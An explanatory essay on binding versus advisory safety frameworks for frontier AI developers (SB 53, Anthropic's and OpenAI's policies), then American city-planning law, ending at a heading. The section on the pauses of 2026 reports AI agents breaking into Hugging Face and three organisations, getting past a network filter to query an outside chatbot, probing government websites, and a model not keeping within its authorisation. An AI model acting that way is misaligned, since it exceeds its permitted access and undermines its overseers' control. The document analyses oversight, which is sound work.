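# Binding and advisory safety frameworks for frontier AI developers

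## What makes a safety plan binding, and what makes it a precondition

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, able to write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Such a model may also help someone build a weapon or break into a network, and its developer learns how much it can help mainly by testing it. Many frontier developers have therefore written safety frameworks, which set out the severe risks the company tests for and the safeguards each level of risk requires. Companies began publishing these plans voluntarily in September 2023. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research group that studies dangerous abilities in AI models.

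The law raises three separate questions about a safety plan: whether to require one, whether to hold the developer to it, and whether to forbid training or release until it is in place. Using the word "binding" tends to obscure the differences between them.

### How a safety framework works

Most frameworks rest on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stated safeguards once a model reaches them. In the version of Anthropic's policy that METR compared, one threshold is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A threshold comes with an if-then commitment, meaning that if a model has ability X, safeguard Y must be in place. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer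 that commits to tighter security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring if its model can meaningfully help novices to create and use such weapons.

Security safeguards protect the model weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that a thief could copy to run the model. Deployment safeguards use filters, monitoring or restricted access to limit what users can get out of the model. Companies sometimes respond differently depending on which kind is missing. Under its framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Emirati company G42 restricts release if a deployment safeguard is missing and pauses further development if a security safeguard is missing. Meta instead bases its response on the level of risk, withholding release at "high" and stopping development at "critical". METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting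 release and eight set conditions for halting development.

Internal bodies usually decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold and how the company should respond. NVIDIA gives each model a risk score. At the fourth of five risk levels, the head of a business unit must approve the risk assessment. At the fifth, an independent committee must approve it, and Bengio and colleagues give NVIDIA's own AI ethics committee as an example. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models used to derive the thresholds.

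The company that has to meet the rules can also rewrite them. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 after a model called Astra came close to the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the threshold, the first of the company's models to do so, and needed stronger safeguards. A rewrite can tighten rules as well as loosen them, and Constantin puts the extra computing needed for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

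### Four questions inside one word

Calling a safety plan "binding" may refer to any of four things: whether the plan must exist, who writes its content, what happens after a breach, and whether the activity must wait for the plan. A legislature can decide each one separately.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It requires a "large frontier developer", meaning one whose group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. Frontier developers with less revenue don't need a framework, but they must still publish a short report with each new model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI laws, has the full text.

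The state can write the rules in a safety framework itself, leave them to the developer, or review the developer's rules and send back any that are too weak. SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including thresholds and safeguards, and lets the developer decide what to say about each. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly noted that an earlier draft of the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans". This freedom makes plans hard to compare. OpenAI measures its "High" biological threshold against the tools available in 2021, whereas Google DeepMind measures expected harm against a baseline without generative AI, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether a model that crosses one threshold also crosses the other. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) concludes that a company can therefore justify its chosen speed of release while claiming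 commitments similar to those of its rivals.

A safety plan is binding if an authority or a court can penalise or stop a breach, and advisory if a breach has no legal consequence of its own. Plans under SB 53 are binding because the Act requires developers to comply with them. California's Attorney General has been able to enforce the Act through civil penalties since it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. If a binding plan is vague enough, or if nobody checks, a firm can still settle into paper compliance, producing the required document without changing what it does.

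That leaves the question of waiting, where two quite different rules go by the name of precondition.

### Publication, approval and the three gates

Under a publication condition, a developer must publish a document before or at release, and no official judges whether the document is adequate. SB 53, for example, requires a large developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps the developer took under its framework.

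Under an approval condition, an activity may not begin until an authority has accepted the plan for it. The authority may read the plan alone, or it may ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. China requires a similar approval for some public-facing AI services, though officials assess the model rather than a plan. Providers whose services could sway or mobilise public opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment before release (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

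Either condition has to apply at some stage of a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides that life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A law could require developers to meet the condition before they train a model, use it internally or release it.

A precondition for release guards against misuse by customers, but does little to prevent theft of the weights before release or to stop a model from evading control while only the company's own staff are using it. SB 53's publication condition is of this kind. The Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer need not publish anything before its own engineers start working with the model. For internal use, a large developer must describe in its framework how it reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively, and must send the state's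 Office of Emergency Services a summary of its risk assessments, by default every three months.

A precondition for training applies earliest and is the hardest to write, because nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. The plan has to rely on forecasts or on tests at intervals during the training run. OpenAI's framework, in the version METR compared, uses tests during the run. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, but one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

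### Two ideas from the study of regulation

Legal scholars were thinking about plans of this sort long before frontier models existed. *Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) describes a system in which the government requires each company to write rules suited to its own circumstances, and then enforces them. An agency reviews the rules, with comments from citizens' groups if they wish to give them, and sends them back if they are too weak. It may not approve rules that fall below minimum standards set by the legislature. Once the rules are approved, violating them is against the law. The company runs its own inspection unit, which the government audits. If managers overrule the unit, its director must report them to the agency or face criminal liability.

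Braithwaite proposed the model because firms can inspect themselves far more closely than the state can. At one Australian drug plant he visited, headquarters sent about three inspectors twice a year for more than a week each time, while the health department sent one person for one day a year. He added that firms able to regulate themselves well may not be willing to, which is why the model includes enforcement. His outline also includes approval of a firm's draft, but does not say that the firm must stop work while it revises a rejected one.

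Management-based regulation is the broader idea. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work they target. A technology-based rule prescribes equipment or steps, and a performance-based rule prescribes results. A management-based rule requires the firm to plan how it will identify hazards, choose measures against them, monitor them and correct what goes wrong. The regulator may require planning, implementation or both, and may also require firms to get its approval for their plans. In Massachusetts, factories that use large amounts of toxic chemicals must analyse that use, write a plan to reduce it and have a state-authorised planner certify the plan, but the law does not require them to carry it out.

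Coglianese and Lazer saw the strongest case for rules that require firms to plan where firms differ a good deal or change quickly, and where the government cannot easily measure the results it cares about. Frontier AI fits that description rather well. Developers use different methods and change them often, and a regulator can learn little about the likelihood of a catastrophe from a year without one. This supports requiring developers to plan, but evidence is still needed on whether the plans reduce harm.

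### A safeguard that is six weeks late

An invented case shows how much the four answers matter. Under its framework, a developer will not release a model that passes test X until safeguard Y is working. A model passes X by breaking into a simulated company network without human help, and Y is a monitor that detects and blocks such attacks in real time. A model is scheduled for release on 2 March. On 1 March it passes X, and the engineers report that Y, due that day, will not be ready until 12 April.

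If the framework is voluntary, the developer may release on 2 March. Doing so breaks its commitment, and customers or staff may make it regret that, but no authority can penalise the breach itself. A company that keeps advertising a promise it has dropped might violate the general law on deceptive statements, but that duty does not come from the plan. The developer can also rewrite the rule on the evening of 1 March, release the next morning and claim that it followed its framework.

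Now suppose a publish-and-follow law requires the developer to publish its framework and comply with it. Releasing on 2 March would be unlawful under its current framework. The law in effect makes the developer's private gate enforceable, but no official has to approve the release, and any penalty comes afterwards. At SB 53's rates, one violation costs at most $1 million. The smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer takes in about $58 million every six weeks, so a developer that cared only about money might well release and pay the penalty.

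The developer could more easily escape the rule by amending its framework. Under AGORA's text of SB 53, a developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. If it had changed the rule on 1 March, it could have published its explanation as late as 31 March, when Y was still twelve days away. The section on frameworks sets no minimum standard for an amended framework. It does forbid materially false or misleading statements about compliance, so the developer could not skip Y and then tell the public that Y was running.

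A publication condition without a duty to follow the framework is weaker still. The developer may release on 2 March if it has published the required report by then, even if it truthfully reports that the model passed X and that Y does not exist yet. The condition delays release only for as long as the report takes to write. It still has some force, because a developer may not want to publish that statement. SB 53 combines this condition with the duty to comply, so it is stricter than either requirement alone.

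Under an approval condition at release, the developer cannot release a model until the authority accepts its proposal. The developer might propose a release to two hundred vetted customers, with staff reviewing their requests by hand until 12 April. The authority may accept that within days, refuse it, or still be considering it when Y is finished.

Whether a safety plan can block a release depends largely on what the authority approved. Suppose that in January it approved a framework that includes safeguard Y, and the law requires nothing further. If the developer then releases a model in March without Y, it departs from the approved plan, but nobody has a duty to prevent the release. To block it, the law must also require the developer to follow the approved plan, or require new approval for each release based on evidence that the safeguards work.

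The stage at which the gate applies matters as much as who controls it. If it applies only at release, the developer's engineers can lawfully use the model for all six weeks, and the whole period may fall between two of the quarterly summaries that SB 53 requires. A gate at internal use would also prevent the engineers from using the model, unless the plan allowed for testing and repair. A gate at training would have applied months earlier, when the authority could have asked why the developer was starting the run without a finished Y.

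### Binding without a gate, and a gate without content

American meat and poultry plants have worked for years under plans that are binding but are not a precondition in the approval sense. Each plant must identify the points in its process where contamination can occur, set limits for them and keep records. Coglianese and Lazer note that the federal inspection service does not have to approve a plant's plan in advance. The service can later find the plant in violation if the plan falls short of the government's requirements or if the plant ships contaminated food. SB 53 likewise requires developers to comply with their frameworks without requiring prior approval, and under both regimes the firm chooses its own limits. But a meat plant that ships contaminated food is in violation even if it kept to its limits, whereas SB 53's section on frameworks has no separate test of whether a developer's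 limits are good enough.

Conversely, a precondition for release may require little protection against catastrophic risk. A developer meets SB 53's condition for release by publishing its transparency report, whether its thresholds are strict or lax. For a frontier developer below the law's revenue cutoff, the report can be limited to details such as a website, a release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Requiring official approval does not solve this problem on its own, because officials can only apply the criteria they have. To pass the Chinese assessment, a provider must show, among other things, that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination and respects individual rights. These requirements can be demanding, but Zhang and colleagues find that China's rules mainly target harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophe. They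 recommend that Chinese regulators add evaluations for catastrophic risk and require frontier developers to maintain safety frameworks, which developers do not need to pass the current assessment.

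## Voluntary company frameworks and how far they were kept

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. It keeps the old versions online, so anyone can trace across them its promise to stop if its safety measures fell behind its models.

### The promise of 2023

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely based on American biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Claude 2, its model at the time, was at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse above what search engines and textbooks allow, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without help. The company had to secure the weights before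 training an ASL-3 model and guard against misuse before deploying one. It committed to pause scaling, delay deployment, or both if its ability to build models outpaced its ability to meet those requirements. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called this commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

Anthropic backed the promise with a fairly exact procedure. It would test a model every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which measures improvements in training methods as well as added computing power. It aimed to have the tests trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach the danger level, so that a model just under the trigger could grow fourfold before the next test and still be below that level. If a test triggered and the security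 measures were not ready, training would stop while staff checked whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, they would write a better one and update the policy before resuming training. If the model really was close to the next level, training could not resume until the company had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model was already past it, the company would lock down the weights, and senior managers would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

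Anthropic said in a footnote that rivals' dangerous models would not excuse its own. Another passage allowed it to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments.

Anthropic's 2023 policy set conditions that had to be met for training and for release, which is more than SB 53 now requires. But the company's own board controlled both sets of conditions. The board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body, and the company only had to publish the change before it took effect.

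### Easing the rules one at a time

Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024, when it issued version 2.0. Its change log (Anthropic, 2026) lists the shortfalls. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. In one domain, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin. The company had also switched to new autonomy tests without updating the policy, although the old wording may have required an update. Anthropic judged that these shortfalls posed minimal risk, which is easy to believe for the models of 2024.

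After two of those lapses, Anthropic relaxed the rule it had missed. It lengthened the test interval from three months to six because the shorter one had produced rushed tests, and it dropped the fixed margin because its methods could not establish one with confidence. Both explanations are reasonable, but in each case the company that missed the requirement also decided that the requirement was at fault, as a voluntary plan allows.

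Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) changed what would happen if a safeguard was late. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If no interim measure was good enough, the company would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would still pause the training of equally or more capable models until the security standard was in place, but training no longer had to wait for the safeguards against misuse.

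Version 2.0 also tightened one rule by requiring Anthropic to show that a model was far enough below each threshold, or else treat the model as having crossed it. This mattered in practice because, by Anthropic's account, some later models came close to thresholds without clearly crossing them, and the company applied the stronger safeguards anyway.

Two smaller revisions followed in 2025, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In March the company withdrew its commitment to define the tests for each new level before reaching the level below it, and promised instead to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing the weights. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat it was concerned about involved large numbers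 of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that threat. The argument may be right, but Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month that it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with the central commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

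### If a rival goes first

A footnote in version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contradicted the 2023 footnote. Under the new one, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

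OpenAI adopted a similar clause six months later. Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI would release a model only if it rated the remaining risk "medium" or lower, and would develop a model further only if that rating was "high" or lower. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the other developer's.

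OpenAI's clause requires an actual release by a rival, whereas Anthropic could have acted on a forecast. Neither company gave outsiders a say in whether the conditions were met. Such clauses can also trigger one another. If one company lowers its safeguards because a careless rival has released a model, a third can cite both to justify lowering its own, and each can truthfully claim that its own step added little risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that several companies measured risk relative to competitors and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

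### What replaced the pledge

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 and dropped the general promise to pause. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

For models that could help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's own commitments nearly match the recommendations for developers. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as those it already has. The commitments and recommendations differ more for models able to automate the work of large research teams. The recommendation is that a developer show that no user, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by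 using the model or stealing its weights. Anthropic itself plans ambitious security research, full logs of its AI development and regular alignment assessments, but it does not guarantee how safe the result will be.

Two kinds of document now serve much of the purpose that the pledge did. The first is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic grades itself on and describes as "not hard commitments". One goal was to find ways around its own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such finds. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed this on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The second is a Risk Report, due every three to six months, in which the company assesses its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's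 *Risk Report* (2026) for August makes its case on misaligned models in eight numbered claims, followed by a section on how the argument might fail. This is close to a safety case and gives outside experts much more to criticise than the bare pledge did.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If their argument depends heavily on the risks that rivals already pose, the board and the Trust must also approve the report. Version 3.0 required outside review only when a report covered a "highly capable" model and the public copy omitted important information. In April 2026, according to the policy's change log, the company strengthened this requirement by allowing the Trust to request a review at any time and to approve the reviewers. In July it reduced the number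 of employees who had to receive the fully unredacted report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200.

Anthropic still commits, in an appendix, to delay in two situations. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

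Now suppose that, in the invented case, the late safeguard is six weeks away and a careless rival is one month behind. Under the 2023 text, Anthropic could not release the model, and the rival would matter only if its conduct amounted to an extreme emergency. Under the 2024 text, Anthropic could release the model with an equally good interim measure, or invoke the footnote and lower the requirement. Under version 3.0, neither situation in the appendix applies, because the rival is too close for Anthropic to claim a clear lead and too careless to count as safe. Anthropic may then release the model and explain its decision, unless the missing safeguard is one it has promised to keep regardless.

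The duty to delay also depends heavily on what "highly capable" means. In version 3.0, Anthropic set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In July 2026 it clarified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if it estimated that progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. It reasoned that such a trend might simply continue, with AI making up for slowdowns elsewhere. This is a defensible way to detect runaway acceleration, but it means that models could take over much of Anthropic's research before the duty could apply.

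### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) wrote when it announced the rewrite that the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that it was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, partly because stronger models were available by the time it ended. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act together, but American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

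This explains why the policy failed to persuade other people. It is a weaker reason for Anthropic to release itself from its promise, since version 2.0 already specified what the company should do when it was unsure.

The feasibility argument is stronger. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, an American research institute, on what it would take to protect model weights from the most capable states. RAND called this "currently not possible" and thought it would probably need help from the national security community. A company that promises to pause until it has such protection may be promising to stop permanently. Openly withdrawing the promise was better than keeping it in name by defining the higher levels loosely, which Anthropic wrote would have undermined the policy's spirit.

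Its remaining argument concerns collective action. If one developer pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen". It considered the burden of meeting the ASL-3 requirements reasonable, but expected a much heavier one at higher levels. It withdrew the general promise before reaching those levels, so the hardest part of the pledge was never tested. Anthropic says the policy led it to develop better filters against weapons misuse. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks soon after the first version.

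The policy advocate Nathan Calvin made the opposing case in the autumn of 2026. One complaint reproduced in thezvi's newsletter post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* is that version 3.0 abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered in part by listing sacrifices the company had made, including supporting SB 53, filtering biological questions aggressively and delaying its Mythos model. These actions count in Anthropic's favour, but they don't fully answer the objection, because Calvin was asking what the company is bound to do in future.

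Calvin also complained about Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document through which the company partly addresses SB 53. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, and Calvin says the compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, the Attorney General can't enforce the policy that people read and argue about, and the enforceable framework covers the period before release less fully.

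### Promises to governments, and two attempts to score them

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They agreed, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and report publicly on what their models could do. The White House set no penalties for breaking the commitments and created no way to check whether companies kept them.

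In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and others joined later. The signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework is hard to reconcile with the second commitment, but each company sets its own thresholds under the commitments, so Anthropic could argue that it has crossed none.

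Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how well companies had kept the first set of promises. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

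The last result has several possible explanations. A company with excellent security may have good reason to keep the details private, and would score zero if it did. Only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly, and some signatories hardly develop models of their own. The scores therefore measure disclosure, but they are still useful to anyone who wants to hold the companies to their word, because an outsider in 2024 could not tell a well-protected laboratory from a careless one. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be specific, fit each company's role and allow the public to verify them.

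*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the written text of twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In December 2025 the scores ranged from 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company could have reached 54% by adopting its peers' best practice on every criterion.

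Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unidentified dangers, and none reached 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Many gave themselves discretion by writing that they "may consider" a pause or would act "as appropriate", often without making clear who had the final say. Seven of the twelve had nothing on internal audit.

A company may do more than it writes down, so a low score does not prove bad conduct. High scores also offer little protection. Anthropic's framework ranked first in December 2025, but the company withdrew its central promise two months later.

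### The stops of 2026

OpenAI, the top scorer for disclosure, halted some of its work three times in 2026. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. On 18 August the company announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding success at tasks, and the pause covered training that prepares OpenAI's latest models for deployment. *Path to Astra* reports that OpenAI also held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August.

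According to Reuters in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra would reach "Critical" for cyberattack ability, and it had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development at that level, which is a good reason to stop work that lacks them. The framework does less to explain the wider training pause, which seems to have been mainly a response to the break-in.

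A second training pause came in September. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traced it to 20 September, when an agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), linked the pause instead to agents probing American government websites over the summer. Both reports attribute the pause to the agents' actions, and neither mentions a newly crossed threshold.

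Days later, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. The framework's rule on safeguards at "Critical" may have required this decision, since OpenAI had announced on 1 September that the original Astra had reached that level. But OpenAI decides whether its own safeguards are adequate, and it could have concluded that monitoring would deal with the problem.

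Anthropic's pause in the summer had a similar cause. In late July it disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments (simulated settings where a model learns by trial and error) for several weeks. The appendix to its policy did not require this, because the duty to delay there depends on the position of competitors, but Anthropic had made clear in April that it remained free to pause in other circumstances.

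If the companies had carried on, few people could have objected effectively. Staff and directors could have argued against it. Anthropic employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously, but continuing to train would not have breached the company's commitments on delay. California's Attorney General could have acted under SB 53 only if the company's published framework clearly required a stop and he knew the facts. The tests that counted against GPT-6.1 Astra were internal, and the decision became public through a newspaper.

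Unlike the others, the latest stop followed no incident, according to the company. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pre-training its next model, usually the first stage in building one, in January 2027 instead of November. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that he attributed the delay of at least six weeks to higher standards for protecting the weights and for alignment, and that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, instead describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic could be doing both, but only a delay to training would keep the next model from existing in the meantime.

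This delay complicates Anthropic's case for version 3.0. Nine months after arguing that one developer's pause could leave the world less safe, Anthropic slowed down on its own. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Investors did not appear to mind, at least at first. Anthropic had recently gone public, and HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* cites a Financial Times report that its shares were up 8%. A single company can evidently withstand a short pause, but this does not show that one would accept a year-long pause with a rival about to overtake it, which is the situation the 2023 promise was supposed to cover.

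Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. In the same essay, Amodei called for a law that would require companies to assess risks before training a frontier model and let regulators block training as well as release. Until such a law exists, Anthropic decides for itself whether it has met the new standard.

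## City plans in American law: advisory by default, binding in some states

A comprehensive plan, also called a master plan or general plan, sets out in maps and text how a local government wants its land used over the coming decades. It usually covers housing, roads, parks, and commercial and industrial areas. A zoning ordinance is a local law that divides the territory into districts and regulates what owners may build in each, including the height and use of buildings. A permit lets one owner carry out one project. In theory, the plan guides the zoning, and officials apply the zoning when they decide whether to grant a permit.

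For most of the twentieth century, the law in most states required permits to follow zoning but did not require zoning to follow the city's plan. An owner could not get a permit for a factory in a residential district, but the council could rezone the district for factories even if its own plan showed houses there. City plans were then roughly like voluntary safety frameworks now, since the body responsible for the plan could depart from it without penalty. Some states have since made the plan binding on the council, and the two approaches have coexisted for about fifty years.

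### The two model acts

Many American planning laws are based on two model acts from the 1920s. An advisory committee appointed by Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, drafted the acts. States were free to copy as much of them as they liked.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *A Standard State Zoning Enabling Act* (1926) was a model state law giving cities the power to zone. Earlier versions had circulated since 1922, and nineteen states had used it in whole or in part by 1925. It required that zoning regulations "be made in accordance with a comprehensive plan", which, according to a note, would prevent haphazard or piecemeal zoning. The act did not define a comprehensive plan. The drafting committee thought that "definitions are generally a source of danger" because they narrow the meaning of words, and it expected no difficulty from leaving them out.

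The companion act, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *A Standard City Planning Enabling Act* (1928), came two years later. It allowed a city to create a planning commission of nine members, most of them private citizens, to write a master plan. The drafting committee made this optional because it had already seen mandatory planning produce compliance in name only. The committee noted that one state had required a planning board in every town of 10,000 people or more, and that many of those boards "exist only on paper".

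The commission adopted the plan after a public hearing, by at least six of nine votes, and the council did not vote on it. The committee reasoned that a plan should last for decades, whereas a council represents the public only for its own term and might be hostile to a plan that its defeated predecessor had approved. Because the council had no vote on the plan, the plan could not finally bind it.

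The act did give the plan some force over public works. Once the commission had adopted the plan, the city could not build a street, park or public building without first asking the commission. If the commission objected, the council needed a two-thirds vote to go ahead. The drafters wanted to make the council reconsider, but they left it the final decision.

In one area, the act made planning a precondition. A commission could not review and approve new subdivisions, in which an owner divides land into lots for sale or building, until it had adopted a plan for major streets (Meck 2000, *The Legislative Requirement That Zoning and Land Use Controls Be Consistent...*). This condition limited the regulator's own power.

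### How the plan disappeared into the zoning map

The zoning act referred to a plan, but no model statute yet told cities how to make one. Many cities zoned without a plan, and owners who disliked the result argued in court that the zoning was invalid. Judges had to either strike down many ordinances or find a plan somewhere. Edward Sullivan and Thomas Pelham, two lawyers whom Meck quotes, write that the courts "fudged" by finding the plan in the zoning maps themselves. This saved the ordinances but left no standard for later cases, because an amended map "would always be in accordance with" itself.

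In 1952, a Connecticut court applied a test for a comprehensive plan that almost any ordinary zoning ordinance would pass. It held that Bethel's zoning regulations expressed such a plan because they covered nearly the whole town, had no time limit, kept most of the town residential and left some districts open for other uses.

Two years earlier, Connecticut's courts had refused to let another town, Stratford, rely on a written plan, though they later found a plan for Bethel in its zoning. Stratford's planning board had rejected a subdivision because the proposal did not account for a future road along Long Island Sound shown in the master plan. The court ordered the town to approve the subdivision, reasoning that the council had adopted the plan only as a preliminary guide and that no regulation required anyone to comply with it. The town had also held no public hearing.

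California's Supreme Court went further in 1949, in a case where a Los Angeles landowner argued that the planning commission could not impose conditions on his subdivision because the city had not yet adopted a master plan. The court answered that the uniform conditions already imposed in the district amounted to "the practical adoption of a master plan". Haar objected in *The Master Plan* (1955) that a plan of this kind no longer sets a goal and only records what the city has already done.

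Whether the courts misread the model act is open to dispute. Daniel Mandelker, a professor of land-use law, took its notes to mean that a city should review local conditions before zoning but need not prepare a separate plan. Meck concluded from the committee's unpublished papers that the drafters did have a separate study in mind. Edward Bassett, the New York lawyer who wrote most of the act, had used the phrase "well-considered plan" in a 1922 draft. He borrowed it from New York's city charter, where it had led the city to prepare a long study of congestion, light and conflicting uses before it zoned. Harland Bartholomew, a planning consultant, suggested "comprehensive city plan" instead. Bassett replaced "well-considered" with "comprehensive" but left out "city".

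Bartholomew wanted a separate document, and in 1928 he listed what it should contain, from population density to a plan for transit. But he was only one outside reviewer, and Bassett did not adopt all of his suggestion. Bassett later argued that a master plan should serve solely to help the planning board do its work. The papers are good evidence that the drafters expected cities to study before they zoned, but much weaker evidence that Bassett wanted the study to control what the council did afterwards.

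### Haar's impermanent constitution

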